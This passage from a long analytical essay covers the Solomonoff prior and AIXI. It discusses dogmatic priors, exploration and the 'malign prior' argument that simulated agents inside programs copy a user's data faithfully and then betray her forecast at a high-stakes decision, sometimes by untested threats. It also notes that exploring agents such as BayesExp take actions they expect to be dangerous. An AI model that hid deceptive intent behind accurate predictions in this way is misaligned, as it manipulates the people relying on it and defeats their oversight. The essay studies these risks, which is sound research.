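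A different construction makes an agent with a finite lifetime indifferent between all policies. Suppose she will make m choices, each either 0 or 1. Leike and Hutter define a machine that uses the first m bits of each program to determine which of her choices to flip before they reach the environment. All patterns of flips are equally likely, so whatever she chooses, the environment is equally likely to receive any sequence of choices, and every policy has the same expected value.

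Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal across all computable environments, so AIXI's Pareto optimality is no reason to prefer it. If a rival policy differs from a given policy in some situation, there is an environment that leads to that situation, then gives maximum rewards forever for following the given policy and none for following the rival. The rival therefore cannot do at least as well in every environment. They conclude that AIXI is a theory relative to the choice of machine, though they allow that it may still serve as a gold standard.

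Leike and Hutter's estimates suggest that requiring short compilers to and from some agreed machine would not be enough to rule out dogmatic priors. In the example, imitating the ordinary machine on the dogmatic one takes about seven extra bits. The compiler in the other direction has to describe the ordinary machine, the favoured policy and the strength of the dogma, but the favoured policy, "do nothing", has a very short description.

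As Wyeth points out, AIXI's estimate of the rewards from its own policy still approaches the true value with probability 1. The dogmatic agent can therefore correctly predict how much reward it will get by doing nothing. But the guarantee does not cover actions the agent never takes, and it has to estimate their value in order to choose. Good forecasts are thus weak evidence that an agent is choosing well, since its estimates for the rejected options may never have been tested.

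### Exploration and supervised training

An obvious remedy is to make the agent explore. Leike and Hutter discuss BayesExp, Tor Lattimore's modification of a Bayesian agent that adds periods of exploration. Whichever universal machine it uses, BayesExp achieves weak asymptotic optimality, which means that in every computable environment the average gap between the value of its policy and the best possible value goes to zero. Strong asymptotic optimality requires the gap itself to go to zero, and Lattimore and Hutter (2011) prove in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* that no agent can achieve it.

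To meet even the weak version, BayesExp must sometimes take actions that it considers very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. An agent can also meet the standard by getting permanently stuck somewhere bad, because the standard compares her with the best she can do from where she is. If every option left to her is poor, she can easily choose the best one. The guarantee is therefore of little use to a decision-maker who gets only one chance at something important.

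Exploration is safer when mistakes are reversible. Leike and Hutter note that a Bayesian agent learns to act optimally if she looks further and further ahead and her hypotheses include only a certain class of worlds in which she can always get back to where she was. But this is a strong assumption about the world, and the universal prior was meant to work without such assumptions.

Other defenders would have a supervisor direct the agent's exploration. Wyeth, for example, suggests that people could give AIXI a suitable history to learn from. The supervisor overrides the agent's choices for a while and makes it try a variety of actions. This works very well against the trap described above, which predicts a reward of 0 forever after the first forbidden action. One positive reward after such an action refutes that prediction and leaves the agent with the ordinary prior. A long enough training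 phase can correct many other bad beliefs too.

The length of training needed depends on the prior, and no single length is enough for every universal prior. A different trap might punish only disobedience that occurs after the first million steps. Describing that delay takes few extra bits, and a million steps of training would provide no evidence against the trap. For any particular prior, the total weight on such delayed traps shrinks as training gets longer, but it can shrink extremely slowly because some enormous numbers have very short descriptions.

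Training also cannot test actions that the supervisor is unwilling to try. Suppose the agent's prior gives a large weight to a world just like ours, except that destroying the sun would bring enormous rewards. Even a supervisor who understood the problem could not correct it by experiment. Training is a good way to correct bad beliefs about actions that are safe to test, but for irreversible actions the agent needs a prior that was reasonable from the start.

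### Worlds that no program can generate

The difficulties with action arise even when a program generates the user's world. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about decision theory, considers the possibility that no program does. In *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* (2010), he claims that an agent who maximises expected utility with the universal prior could never realise that the prior was wrong, whereas people suspect that it is. The standard example is a halting oracle, a device that can tell for any program whether it will ever stop. Alan Turing proved that no program can do this, so the universal prior includes no hypothesis in which a black box is a halting oracle. An agent using the prior will therefore never believe that the box is one, however many hard problems it solves, although a person might well be convinced.

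One commenter asks whether we have any reason besides intuition to trust the person over the prior, since nobody knows whether our universe is computable. The question is fair because a program could also have produced any finite list of correct answers. Another doubts that the agent is making a mistake, since an agent that loses money by betting on an uncomputable sequence may not be trying to make money. A third replies that if the agent loses because it expects the wrong sequence, its beliefs are at fault, whatever its goals.

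Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on artificial intelligence, had given a stronger defence a year earlier, in a mailing-list exchange that Wei Dai began with *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution* (2009). He argued that the universal prior does not have to assume a computable world, because it competes with every computable way of forecasting the world, including the forecasts of a person who believes in uncomputable physics. For the black box, a program can give even odds on each answer and near certainty that later checks will confirm it. The universal prior includes this program, so the user can learn to rely on the box without a hypothesis that describes it correctly.

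The bound on log loss supports Yudkowsky, since it holds for every sequence. Wei Dai replied with a case in which good log loss does not lead to good bets. A being that can compute the universal prior always makes the next symbol the opposite of the one that someone using the prior thinks more likely. She gets every symbol wrong, and someone who always guesses 0 will beat her by an ever-growing margin. Yudkowsky expected her probabilities to approach 1/2, so that her total log loss would exceed that of a fair-coin forecaster by only a finite amount. Both can be right, because Hutter's bound on the losses from decisions is an average over data from a computable source, and this sequence has no computable source.

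Yudkowsky objected that an opponent who can calculate your choices in advance will defeat any method, and asked for a more natural example. Dai offered a game based on the busy beaver numbers. BB(n) can be defined as the longest running time of any halting n-bit program, and it grows faster than any computable function. The data consist of BB(1) ones, then BB(2) ones, then BB(4) ones and so on, with a 0 after each run. A bet on 1 always pays 2^(−100), and a bet on 0 pays 1 if the symbol is 0.

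After the first few rounds, a person should always bet on 1, because the next 0 is so far away that the tiny payments she collects while waiting will total far more than 1. But a user of the universal prior bets on 0 whenever she gives it a probability above 2^(−100). As in the sunrise example, that probability spikes at points with a short description, such as when the current run is exactly twice as long as the last one. Almost all these bets lose, and over infinitely many runs the user's shortfall grows without limit. The person can prove that always betting on 1 is better, even though she cannot compute the busy beaver numbers or the expected value of a bet on 0.

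Dai's game shows that someone with limited computing power can make better decisions than a user of the exact universal prior, because she can reason about probabilities that she cannot compute. The game is weaker evidence that the prior would mislead anyone in practice, since the loss from each mistake is 2^(−100) and the mistakes soon become extremely rare. Dai suggests another sequence in which the runs grow much more slowly, but that too is a mathematical construction, and few practical decisions involve anything like it.

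A larger prior that included uncomputable worlds would not solve the problem for good. Dai's original argument adapts Berry's paradox, which concerns the smallest number that cannot be defined in a given number of words. Given any precisely defined prior over a list of objects, we can choose a tiny threshold that has a short name and pick out the first object whose probability falls below it. This describes the object briefly, so a prior that favoured everything with a short description would give it a much higher probability. Sterkenburg reaches a similar result for computability. Putnam's argument also applies to forecasters that can consult a halting oracle, and it can be repeated at each higher level.

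Sterkenburg uses these results to ask whether Solomonoff's theory refutes the common Bayesian view that no prior is universal, because every prior makes assumptions that suit only some circumstances. He considers two ways it might. First, the universal prior succeeds in every computable world, but relying on this assumes that our world is computable. Second, as in Yudkowsky's defence, it might do about as well as any method we could use. Sterkenburg compares this to Hans Reichenbach's defence of induction, which held that induction will succeed if any method can. But if we can use only computable methods, we cannot use the universal prior, and Putnam's argument shows that no computable method can take its place.

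Sterkenburg concludes, in line with the common view, that any method someone can actually run has restrictive assumptions built into it. Defenders can still keep the universal prior as an ideal, since an ideal need not be usable. But he thinks its practical advice then amounts to little more than considering as many hypotheses as possible. He would rather people work out what their methods assume and when those assumptions are appropriate.

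## The argument that simulated agents could steer the user

Anyone who treats every program as a hypothesis has to include programs that simulate intelligent beings. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI safety, argued in a 2016 blog post, *What does the universal prior actually look like?*, that some of these beings would have a reason to influence the universal prior. Someone who used it for an important decision could then end up serving their goals instead of her own. Mark Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, restated the argument with examples and answered several objections. ("Malign" describes the effect on the user, since the prior itself is only a set of weights.) The argument has five premises:

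1. Short programs can run whole worlds.
2. Some of these worlds evolve agents with goals, who come to control much of their world.
3. Some of these agents want to influence events in other worlds, including the user's.
4. They can find output rules that read from parts of their world that they control.
5. In those places they reproduce the user's data correctly until she faces an important decision, and then they alter the prediction on which it depends.

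If all five premises are true, the universal prior includes manipulating programs, and no amount of correctly copied data will remove them. How much they affect the user depends on the ratio of their weight to that of the honest programs, and the premises don't specify that ratio.

Suppose she has to decide whether to switch on a new device. Switching it on is worth 10 if the device is safe and −50 if it isn't. The honest programs assign a 1 per cent probability to its being safe, so she should leave it off. But suppose the manipulating programs have nine times the weight of the honest ones, and all predict that the device is safe. Her probability that it is safe is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.01, or about 90 per cent. The expected value of switching it on becomes about 4, so she switches it on.

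### Worlds inside short programs

Xu asks which program would best predict what a particular person will type next. One candidate simulates the person and her surroundings, and another simulates the whole Earth. A third simulates the universe from its beginning and then picks out her typing. The third program may be shorter than the one that simulates the Earth, because the early universe could be much simpler to describe than the Earth is now. It takes far longer to run, but the universal prior ignores running time. A fourth candidate simulates a different universe, whose inhabitants simulate ours, and prints what the person types in their simulation.

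A program as roundabout as the fourth can still be the shortest. Xu illustrates this with an invented programming language in which the programmer has to type every character ten times, except inside quotation marks. The language keeps Python's command for running quoted text as ordinary Python code. The shortest way to write almost any program is therefore to type that command, with each character repeated ten times, and put the rest in quotation marks as normal Python. Similarly, if the user's universal machine makes her own world awkward to describe and another world easy, the shortest program that produces her data may be one that simulates the other world.

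Very simple rules can produce complicated worlds. In John Conway's Game of Life, cells on a grid live or die at each step according to how many of their neighbours are alive. Xu thinks it likely that agents with goals would appear somewhere in a world like this if it ran for long enough, because evolution is a simple process that should occur in many worlds. He also expects such agents to spread, since control over more of their world would help them achieve almost any goal. The evidence is thin, because ours is the only world in which anyone has seen intelligent life evolve. But the argument requires only that some simple worlds produce such agents, so Xu describes it as closer to a claim that something exists than a claim about all worlds.

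### Why simulators would take the trouble

Agents who discovered that their physics was simple could work out that a short program generates their world, and that their behaviour therefore affects the universal prior. If someone in another world uses that prior to make a decision, the agents can affect her decision too. In Xu's example, a user asks what computer program she should write and run next. Agents in other worlds would like her to run one that shares their values, or even one that recreates them in her world, where they could use its resources.

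An obvious objection is that this wouldn't be worth the computation. The simulators would have to find out which worlds contain users of the prior, which of these users face important decisions, and what data they have seen. That could take an enormous amount of computation, which the simulators could instead use for things they value in their own world. The prior ignores running time, but that doesn't answer the objection, because running time still matters to the simulators.

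Xu replies that the simulators may think the effort worthwhile, because most of it doesn't grow with the number of worlds they might influence, and that number is very large. Some worlds will also have far more computing power than others and could simulate simpler worlds fairly easily. He accepts that the actual effort required is an empirical question, and that it would be greater if the user's decision depended on precise details of her history, since the simulation would then have to be very exact.

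If only one suitable world in a thousand tries to steer the user, the total weight of the manipulating programs falls by a factor of a thousand, which is equivalent to making each program about ten bits longer. High resource demands could therefore matter a great deal, but they would have to deter nearly every suitable civilisation to remove the problem.

In *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024), the pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist raises a more basic doubt about whether simulators in a computable world could predict someone who uses an uncomputable prior at all.

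### Finding an output rule

A program that simulates a world also needs an output rule that determines which features of that world to print as data. Xu describes a rule for our universe that starts in 2100 and prints a 1 every hour if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon, and a 0 otherwise. People could make this program print any message by moving iron. The rule's description is so long that the program would have very little weight, so people who wanted to influence the prior would look for simpler rules.

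Simulators in the Game of Life might reason that a rule that reads a cell that was alive at the start is shorter than one that reads an arbitrary cell. A rule that reports the cell's state directly is also shorter than one that reverses it. They could then make the cells near the starting pattern spell out their message. They could also write the same message in many places, concentrating on the ones that are easiest to control.

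The simulators never learn which output rule, if any, is reading their world. But each combination of a world and an output rule is a separate program in the prior. Most of the rules read something irrelevant, and those programs drop out as soon as their output disagrees with the user's data. A program survives if its rule reads a place where the simulators wrote the user's data correctly. The simulators therefore don't need to know the right rule, but the rules they cover must have enough combined weight.

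Xu considers two reasons why simulators might not be able to control the simple rules. One is that the simplest rules may start reading at the beginning of time, long before any agents evolve. He answers that an honest program has the same difficulty, because the user's data also start late in the history of her world. Some very large numbers also have short descriptions, so "start at step 2^1000" takes only a few extra bits. Simulators could prepare their message and wait for such a moment.

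The other reason is speed, since a rule might read a cell at every step of the Game of Life, and nobody in that world could simulate the Earth fast enough to keep up. Xu suggests that the simulators could finish the calculation first and transmit the results later. If the laws of their world prevented them from changing a cell that quickly, they would use the simplest rule they could control.

### Why the betrayal adds no length

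*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes a forecast that simulators might want to alter. A group gives a predictor a long sequence of sensor bits and asks it for the next ones. Someone in a sealed room will produce those bits after thinking for a year, and the group wants her answer now. Simulators who have reproduced the sensor data correctly could continue it with their own message, written to give them control of the group's system. The group won't learn that the prediction was false until the year is over, and by then they may have acted on it.

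Many readers object that a program that predicts correctly and then switches to deception must be longer than one that keeps predicting correctly. This is true if the program has to contain an instruction to switch. In the earlier example with the data 0101, the program that changed to an endless run of 1s was four bits longer than the competing program, and so one-sixteenth as probable.

Xu answers that a manipulating program contains no such instruction. It specifies a world's physics, its starting state and an output rule, without mentioning the user, her data or the time at which the predictions turn false. The agents who evolve in that world decide to predict her data correctly, because this keeps their program consistent with what she observes, and they decide later when to stop. Their decisions follow from the physics and the starting state, so the program needs no extra bits to encode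 them.

Similarly, suppose a program simulates the solar system and prints a 1 on days when a total eclipse is visible from London and a 0 on all other days. It may print a hundred thousand 0s before its first 1. The date of the eclipse follows from the laws of motion and the starting positions of the planets, so nobody had to write it into the program. Adding an instruction to ignore eclipses and keep printing 0s would make the program longer.

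Xu's reply therefore shows that a world whose agents eventually deceive the user need not take more bits to describe than one whose agents never do. It does not show that a program simulating either world is shorter than an honest program for the user's data. The reply also depends on the agents arising naturally. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth (2025) points out that a program that had to define intelligence would be shorter if it used that definition to find the user in her own world and left out the simulators.

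### Simulators with opposing aims

If many civilisations try to influence the same decision, they will probably want different things. Their efforts might then cancel out, with as many pushing the user towards each option as away from it. Since they can foresee this, they might not try.

Xu doubts that their efforts would be so evenly matched. One simple world may have most of the influence on any particular universal machine, since a program 20 bits shorter than the next shortest has about a million times the weight. Civilisations with different values will also care about different decisions, so any given decision may interest only a few of them.

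Xu suggests that even 100 civilisations with equal weight and opposing aims could take turns by chance. Each would interfere with a probability of 1 per cent, and so receive a hundredth of the available resources on average. This figure is too optimistic if they choose at random independently of one another. Exactly one would interfere about 37 per cent of the time, none would about 37 per cent of the time, and two or more would clash about 26 per cent of the time. To do better, they would need to agree on whose turn it was. Xu mentions acausal trade, in which parties who cannot communicate cooperate by predicting what the others will do. Wyeth thinks this could be difficult, because the simulators live in computable worlds and cannot compute the universal prior they are all trying to influence.

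Even if opposing simulators cancelled out, so that none of them got its way on average, the user would still lose most of the information in her data. In the device example, if half of the manipulating programs predict that the device is safe and half that it isn't, her probability that it is safe is 0.45 from the manipulating programs plus 0.001 from the honest ones, or about 45 per cent. The honest programs alone would give 1 per cent. If a safe device were worth 100 instead of 10, this difference would be enough to make her switch it on.

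In a reply to Wyeth, quoted in Wyeth's post, Wei Dai argues that someone who thought she might be in one of many simulations would study the directions in which the simulators were likely to push, rather than assume that they balanced. If most of them shared an aim, the prior could favour it even without any agreement among them.

Wyeth had been sceptical of Christiano's argument but now finds no obvious logical flaw in it. He still thinks it requires a lot to be true of the simulators' world. That world must be simple, evolve intelligent life fairly quickly and provide plenty of computing power. Its inhabitants must also care very much about other worlds, and he suspects that caring this much may be a philosophical mistake. If he had to guess, he would say the universal prior is probably not malign in practice.

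### How many betrayals the error bound allows

The bound on total error limits the user's extra log loss to the length of the true hypothesis in bits. It already accounts for manipulating programs, which are part of the prior, so the argument can seem to contradict the bound.

Suppose the true hypothesis takes 1,000 bits to describe and assigns a probability close to 1 to each outcome that occurs. If the user gives the true outcome a probability of 0.001, her log loss is −log₂ 0.001, or about 10 bits, so she can make about 100 such forecasts before she reaches the limit. If she gives it a probability of one in a million, each forecast adds about 20 bits to her loss, and she can make about 50.

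This limit follows from the weights of the programs. For the user to give the truth a probability of 0.001, the programs that predict falsely must have 999 times the weight of those that predict correctly. The true outcome then eliminates the false programs. For a second betrayal, the remaining programs must again divide 999 to 1, so before the first betrayal all the programs together must have had at least a million times the weight of the honest program. Each further betrayal multiplies the required weight by another thousand, or about ten bits.

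An honest program of 1,000 bits starts with a weight of about 10^(−301). For a hundred betrayals, manipulating programs would need a combined weight 10^300 times as large, which is about 9 per cent of the whole prior. A hundred and one would require more weight than the prior contains. Even a hundred is very unlikely, because the manipulating programs would need about as much weight as a single program of three or four bits. But one betrayal would require only the weight of a program of about 990 bits, and five would require that of a program of about 950 bits.

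A single civilisation could be responsible for several betrayals. If it writes different messages in different places, a program whose output rule reads one place might make the first false prediction and be eliminated, while a program that reads another place stays correct until the second false prediction.

The limit weights all forecasts equally, so a mistake of this kind counts as 10 bits whether the user loses the price of an umbrella or everything she has. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes Solomonoff induction as optimal in that it has the lowest cumulative prediction error and makes the fewest mistakes, on average over all computable environments. Simulators can meet both standards by predicting a million unimportant symbols correctly and saving their false prediction for the decision they care about.

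Hutter's bound on decision losses doesn't rule this out either. If someone who knew the truth would lose nothing, the bound for a 1,000-bit hypothesis still allows the user to suffer the maximum loss more than a thousand times.

She also cannot expose the simulators by watching them for a long time before she makes any important decisions. A comment on *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* notes that each false prediction reduces a malicious hypothesis's weight when the true outcome appears. Attackers would therefore predict correctly throughout a long period of passive observation. If they make no false predictions during that period, the data do not change their odds against the honest programs.

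Wyeth thinks the danger should eventually fade. He argues that the moments when simulators might intervene must become rarer, because they have short descriptions and the number of short descriptions is limited. The spikes in the sunrise example become rarer for the same reason, but only slowly. Wyeth accepts that the user might fear an intervention for many years, especially around important events.

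### Threats that never come true

A false prediction lowers the simulators' weight only if the user sees what happens. When she chooses between actions, she sees the result of the one she takes and has to imagine the others. A commenter on Wyeth's post points out that the simulators could make false predictions about the actions she is unlikely to choose.

Suppose that honest programs, with 90 per cent of the total weight, predict that action A is worth 50 more than action B, while manipulating programs, with the other 10 per cent, predict that A is worth 1,000 less. Taking A is then worth 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 1,000, or 55 less than taking B, so she takes B. If both groups predict the same observations after B, what she sees doesn't change their relative weights, and she will make the same choice next time. She can make any number of such choices, because none of them adds to her log loss.

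The dogmatic prior worked in the same way, but Leike and Hutter had to choose an unusual universal machine to create its trap. In Christiano's argument, agents inside the programs create the trap because it serves their goals, so it might arise even on a machine that nobody chose for that purpose.

Simulators could make the threat by running many copies of the user's world. Wyeth imagines a civilisation that simulates important decision-makers and intervenes just after they decide, punishing those who acted against its wishes. A user of the universal prior who thinks she may be in one of these simulations has a reason to obey. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes a similar problem for an AI system that predicts what its cameras will show. If the system assigns a high probability to its data coming from a simulation, it may predict that the people running the simulation will suddenly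 alter the world. Those people could then obtain almost any prediction they wanted by changing what happens in the simulation.

Threats are more durable than promises. If the simulators promise the user a reward for obeying and it doesn't arrive after she obeys, the programs that predicted it lose their weight. A threat, however, remains untested as long as she obeys. She can refute it by disobeying once and seeing that nothing bad happens, but that would be a poor experiment if the honest programs also gave the action some chance of causing a disaster. Another commenter on Wyeth's post replies that a promise may still work if it requires something irreversible first, such as handing over power, because the user discovers the deception too late.

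### Why the argument needs a decision

The simulators in Christiano's argument want to change what happens in another world, and they can do so only if somebody there acts on the universal prior's forecasts. If a mathematician studies the prior but never bases a decision on it, the simulators gain nothing by reproducing her data and altering the prior.

The simulated agents would also concentrate on the decisions that matter most. Xu suggests that they could ignore worlds without life, or without anyone who uses the prior, and accept bad predictions there to make better ones where they have something to gain. The danger would then be greatest in the high-stakes decisions for which the error bound offers the least protection. Xu allows that some agents might want to predict unimportant events because they like being right, but he is unsure whether these agents would do any harm.

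The simulators have a reason to manipulate the prior only if someone uses it to make decisions. Xu imagines that the inhabitants of every world conclude that the prior is dangerous and refuse to use it, which would remove that reason. He thinks this could fail if people in some worlds overlooked the danger or could not coordinate to avoid the prior. People in a world with vast computing power might also start making decisions with a close approximation of the prior as soon as someone there discovered the idea.

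## Whether manipulating programs would outweigh honest ones

Simulated agents can steer the user only if the programs that contain them have enough weight relative to the honest ones. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so the relative weight of two programs depends on the difference in their lengths. Suppose only one manipulating program and one honest program fit the data. If the manipulating program is 10 bits shorter, it has 1,024 times the weight, and the user gives it a probability of 99.9 per cent. If it is 10 bits longer, she gives it about 0.1 per cent. Even that can settle a decision when the stakes are high enough, since a 0.1 per cent chance of losing 100,000 is an expected loss of 100.

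The programs may be hundreds or even millions of bits long, and nobody knows how to measure their lengths. The two sides are therefore arguing about the difference between two large, unknown numbers, and that difference could be small.

### What each program has to contain

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which proposes a system called Scientist AI, argues that honest theories should outweigh manipulative ones. The system would assign shorter theories higher prior probability, so adding 10 bits of instructions for an agent with a hidden agenda would divide a theory's prior by 1,024. Elaborate agendas would take many more bits. The added instructions would also tend to make the theory fit real data less well, lowering its probability further.

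This reasoning works for the world model proposed there, a set of causal variables with a few direct links between them, where describing an agent takes extra bits. It doesn't apply to the manipulating programs that Christiano and Xu have in mind, whose agents evolve from short laws and copy the data on purpose. We have to work out the length of such a program from scratch.

Wei Dai does this in a reply to Wyeth, which *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* quotes. He assumes for simplicity that the user's world and the simulators' world follow the same deterministic laws, P, but start in different conditions. The simulators have colonised their world and built a trillion physical copies of the user's world, with hidden machines that can alter crucial events. The length of the shortest honest program is then about

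K(P) + K(start of the user's world | P) + K(pointer to the user | …),

and the length of the shortest program for one of the copies is about

K(P) + K(start of the simulators' world | P) + K(pointer to the copy | …).

The vertical bar means "given", so K(A | B) is the length of the shortest program that produces A with B as its input. The dots stand for everything earlier in the sum. A pointer is the part of the output rule that specifies where in the world to read the data.

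Suppose, with invented figures, that the laws take 400 bits and each set of starting conditions takes 50. If the pointer to the user takes 250 bits and the pointer to the copy takes 240, the programs are 700 and 690 bits long, and the copy has about a thousand times the weight of the original. The simulators' technology and plans add no bits, because they follow from the laws and the starting conditions. Dai concludes that each copy should have roughly the same weight as the user's real world.

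If the two worlds have different laws, each program must include the laws of its own world. The simulators then gain an advantage if their physics is simpler than the user's. The pointer may also help or hurt them, and it is likely to be long in an honest program. The observable universe has a volume of roughly 4 × 10^80 cubic metres, so picking out one cubic metre by its coordinates takes about 268 bits. Picking out one second in the universe's history takes about 59 more. The program must also specify how to turn the contents of that cubic metre into the user's data.

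The trillion copies may help the simulators less than they seem to. If a pointer gives coordinates in the simulators' world, each copy is as easy to point to as any other place of the same size. A trillion copies then have a trillion times the weight of one, which is worth 40 bits. But a pointer might instead specify the set of copies and then give one copy's number. Numbering a trillion copies takes about 40 bits, so together they have only the weight a single copy would have had. Wyeth writes in a comment that a civilisation running a trillion simulations of someone does not get a trillion times the weight of one running a single simulation.

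This affects another step in Dai's reasoning. He grants that some civilisations will never build such simulations, either because they don't want to or because something stops them. If only one in a thousand builds them, the simulators lose about 10 bits. Dai expects the number of copies to more than make up for this, but extra copies can help only to the extent that they add weight.

### The saving from choosing whom to target

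Wyeth at first thought a manipulating program could not be shorter than an honest one, because the simulators' program also had to pick out the user's planet. He now thinks the simulators have an advantage. Because they want to influence decision-makers, they copy only worlds with life and, within those, only the data that decision-makers receive. Under the universal prior, the data could just as well come from the inside of a star or a cloud of dust, so an honest program that gives the location of a sensor needs bits to rule these places out.

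Simulators can save bits by being selective about whose data they write. Suppose they have a limited number of good places to write data, and each place holds one user's data. If they ignore all but one in a million candidate users, each remaining user's share of the places grows by a factor of a million, which increases that user's weight as much as making the program 20 bits shorter would.

Wyeth also gives a reason to think that this advantage is limited. An honest program could search its world for intelligent life instead of using coordinates if it had a definition of intelligence. It could use the simulators' physical laws as that definition, because running them for long enough produces a world full of intelligent life. Including these laws would add about their length to the honest program, but the manipulating program has to contain them anyway. Wyeth infers that the number of bits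 an honest program needs to find intelligent life can't exceed the length of those laws by much.

His estimate assumes that a short procedure could recognise intelligence in one world from examples in another with different physics. It also covers only the narrowing from all places to those with intelligent life. Simulators can be much more selective, and most of the proposed numbers concern these further choices.

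### Xu's guesses in bits

*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* estimates the saving in two parts. The universal prior depends on the choice of universal machine, and simulators have most influence over users whose machine makes the simulators' world short to describe. Xu is unsure what fraction of users have such a machine, but he thinks between one in a million and one in a billion "seems reasonable". Concentrating on these users would save the simulators 20 to 30 bits. He also guesses that one decision in a thousand is important enough to be worth influencing, which would save another 10 bits. The total is 30 to 40 bits, a factor of between a billion and a trillion.

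Most of this saving is available only against users with a suitable machine. Xu guesses that any particular civilisation will find almost all users' machines unsuitable. A typical user is therefore exposed only if some other civilisation finds her machine suitable. That depends on how many civilisations there are and how their simplest descriptions vary from machine to machine, neither of which Xu estimates.

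Xu estimates how much information it takes to specify a world with agents, using the Game of Life. Programmers who compete to write the shortest code have produced versions of the game in 6, 32, 39 and 96 bytes, depending on the language. He uses the smallest, because the simulators can choose users whose machines suit them. He adds 8 bytes for a starting pattern in a square of 64 cells and about 2 bytes for an output rule, which gives "maybe 16 bytes", or 128 bits. He gives a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes, or 80 to 8,000 bits.

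The starting pattern is the weakest part of this estimate. Xu points out that some 10-cell patterns grow forever, and that a 12-cell pattern in a related game copies itself. But a pattern that copies itself is still far from a civilisation that studies its own physics, and nobody has shown that any 64-cell pattern leads to one. Xu's range also spans 7,920 bits, so the uncertainty is far larger than the saving.

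Xu compares these figures with the data a user would have by the time she made an important decision with the universal prior. Her data would have to show that she was using the prior, which universal machine she had chosen and what she was deciding. He guesses that this takes at least a million bytes, or eight million bits, and admits that the estimate may be somewhat circular. Programs that fit the data would then be at least a million bytes long. Specifying a world with simulators would take at most a thousand of those bytes, leaving nearly a million to specify what would make its inhabitants care about this particular decision.

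The comparison doesn't show that a manipulating program is shorter than an honest one, even if specifying the simulators' world takes few bits relative to the user's data. A short program can produce a long record, such as the first million digits of pi. If the data do contain eight million bits of information, both programs have to supply it. The manipulating program is shorter only if it uses fewer bits in total, regardless of what fraction of them specifies the simulators' world.

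Xu presents all these numbers as guesses. Christiano was bolder in his 2016 post. He thought it plausible that, among programs that do anything interesting, those with simulators had more than a millionth or a billionth of the weight, which corresponds to a single program of 20 to 30 bits. A commenter on *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* complains that purely verbal arguments cannot settle such a question, because we would need to know how many worlds of simulators there are among programs up to a given length, and how many users of the prior among programs up to another. The commenter asks for at least an attempt at numerical estimates.

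### Whether simulators can find a rule they cannot see

In 2021, the AI safety researcher Michael Cohen disputed a different step. He imagined the simulators' world running on the work tapes of a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on tapes. The machine also has an output tape, which it can write on but never read. Nothing written there affects the work tapes, so the inhabitants could know all the laws and the whole history of their world without any evidence of what the machine outputs.

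In Cohen's example, the machine has 80 output instructions, and each can print a 0, print a 1 or print nothing. Even if the inhabitants knew everything else about the machine, they would face 3^80 possible output rules, and singling out one takes about 127 bits. For every rule that prints a 1 in a given situation, an equally likely rule prints a 0. Cohen concluded that the inhabitants could do no better than chance, however intelligent they were. Building a beacon at a special-looking place in their world would be superstition, because they would have no reason to think the place was connected to the output.

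Christiano replied, as Xu did, that the simulators can serve many rules at once without knowing which is right. They could write the data in particle collisions of record energy, star-sized lumps of matter or vast numbers of cameras. If a rule swaps 0s and 1s, its output will be the reverse of the user's data and the program will be eliminated almost at once, so the simulators run no risk of accidentally pushing her in the wrong direction. Reversible rules halve the weight of both the simulators' program and an honest one.

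He also pointed out that a camera's data would be hard to read from outside the user's world. If that world ran on the Game of Life, her data might be a pattern of magnetisation on a hard disk moving through space. None of Cohen's 3^80 rules would print that data. A program that printed it would need many more instructions to find the disk, follow it and decode the pattern. Whoever built the camera gave no thought to making it easy to read from outside, whereas the simulators would put nearly all their effort into making their output easy to read. Christiano challenged Cohen to describe a rule for reading a camera that was simpler than any rule for reading something the simulators could control.

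The reply refutes the claim that the simulators can do no better than chance. Cohen later accepted that he had been wrong to treat them as completely ignorant. Their world's output probably has a short description given the world itself, so writing a particular string somewhere in it makes the machine somewhat more likely to print that string. He still thought this gave them extremely limited and imprecise control.

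However, Christiano's reply does not show that the simulators win. The honest data come from earlier in their world's history, when less was going on, so they are easier to find. Christiano acknowledged that this counted against the simulators but thought the effect was small. His other comparisons rest on judgements about which features of a world are simple to pick out, and neither he nor Cohen wrote down a rule and counted its bits.

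### A more direct honest program

Christiano's simulators search possible worlds for important decisions that depend on the universal prior, then copy the data behind them. Cohen's better objection is that a program could find these decisions and print the data itself, without first simulating a civilisation. It would save as many bits by targeting important decisions as the simulators do, and it would never mislead the user. Both kinds of program would need the same number of bits to pick the user out from the other important decision-makers, so those bits cancel when the two are compared.

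Cohen offered rough estimates of how many bits each program would need:

| What the program has to specify | Cohen's first estimate, in bits |
|---|---|
| A world in which agents emerge | 18 |
| An output that begins only after they have emerged | 18 |
| A correct guess about an output they can control | 40 |
| A decision to write the data of important users | 15 |
| A decision to betray those users later | 5 |
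| **Total for the manipulating program** | **96** |
| **The direct search for important decisions** | **30** |

A gap of 66 bits would leave the manipulating program with almost no weight. Christiano disputed several of the entries. The 20 bits for the two decisions imply that only about one civilisation in a million would attempt the scheme and carry it through, which he found surprisingly low, though not indefensible. He also proposed a manipulating program that needs fewer bits. It would search possible worlds for patterns that agents had deliberately made to attract attention, and print whatever those patterns encoded. It would not need a separate guess about the output, because the agents would be trying to produce the kind of pattern it looks for.

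Cohen agreed that this would save a significant number of bits, and he reduced his 40-bit entry to 25. He tentatively thought that searching for deliberate signals and searching for important decisions would take descriptions of similar length, within about 8 to 15 bits of each other. Christiano thought it extremely likely that signals were easier to specify. The direct program has to pick out important decisions made with the universal prior, so it must define both importance and the version of the prior that people in that world use. The manipulating program needs neither definition, because its agents work out for themselves which decisions matter.

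Their disagreement ended up here, and I can find no argument on either side that settles it. A difference of 15 bits is a factor of about 33,000, so either view would give the user a nearly one-sided answer. The estimates are far too rough to show which view is right. Cohen's range for his 40-bit entry ran from 18 to 150 bits, which is wider than the whole gap of 66 bits, and it was only a 50 per cent range for what he would say after another hour's thought.

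### Whether the simulators would bother

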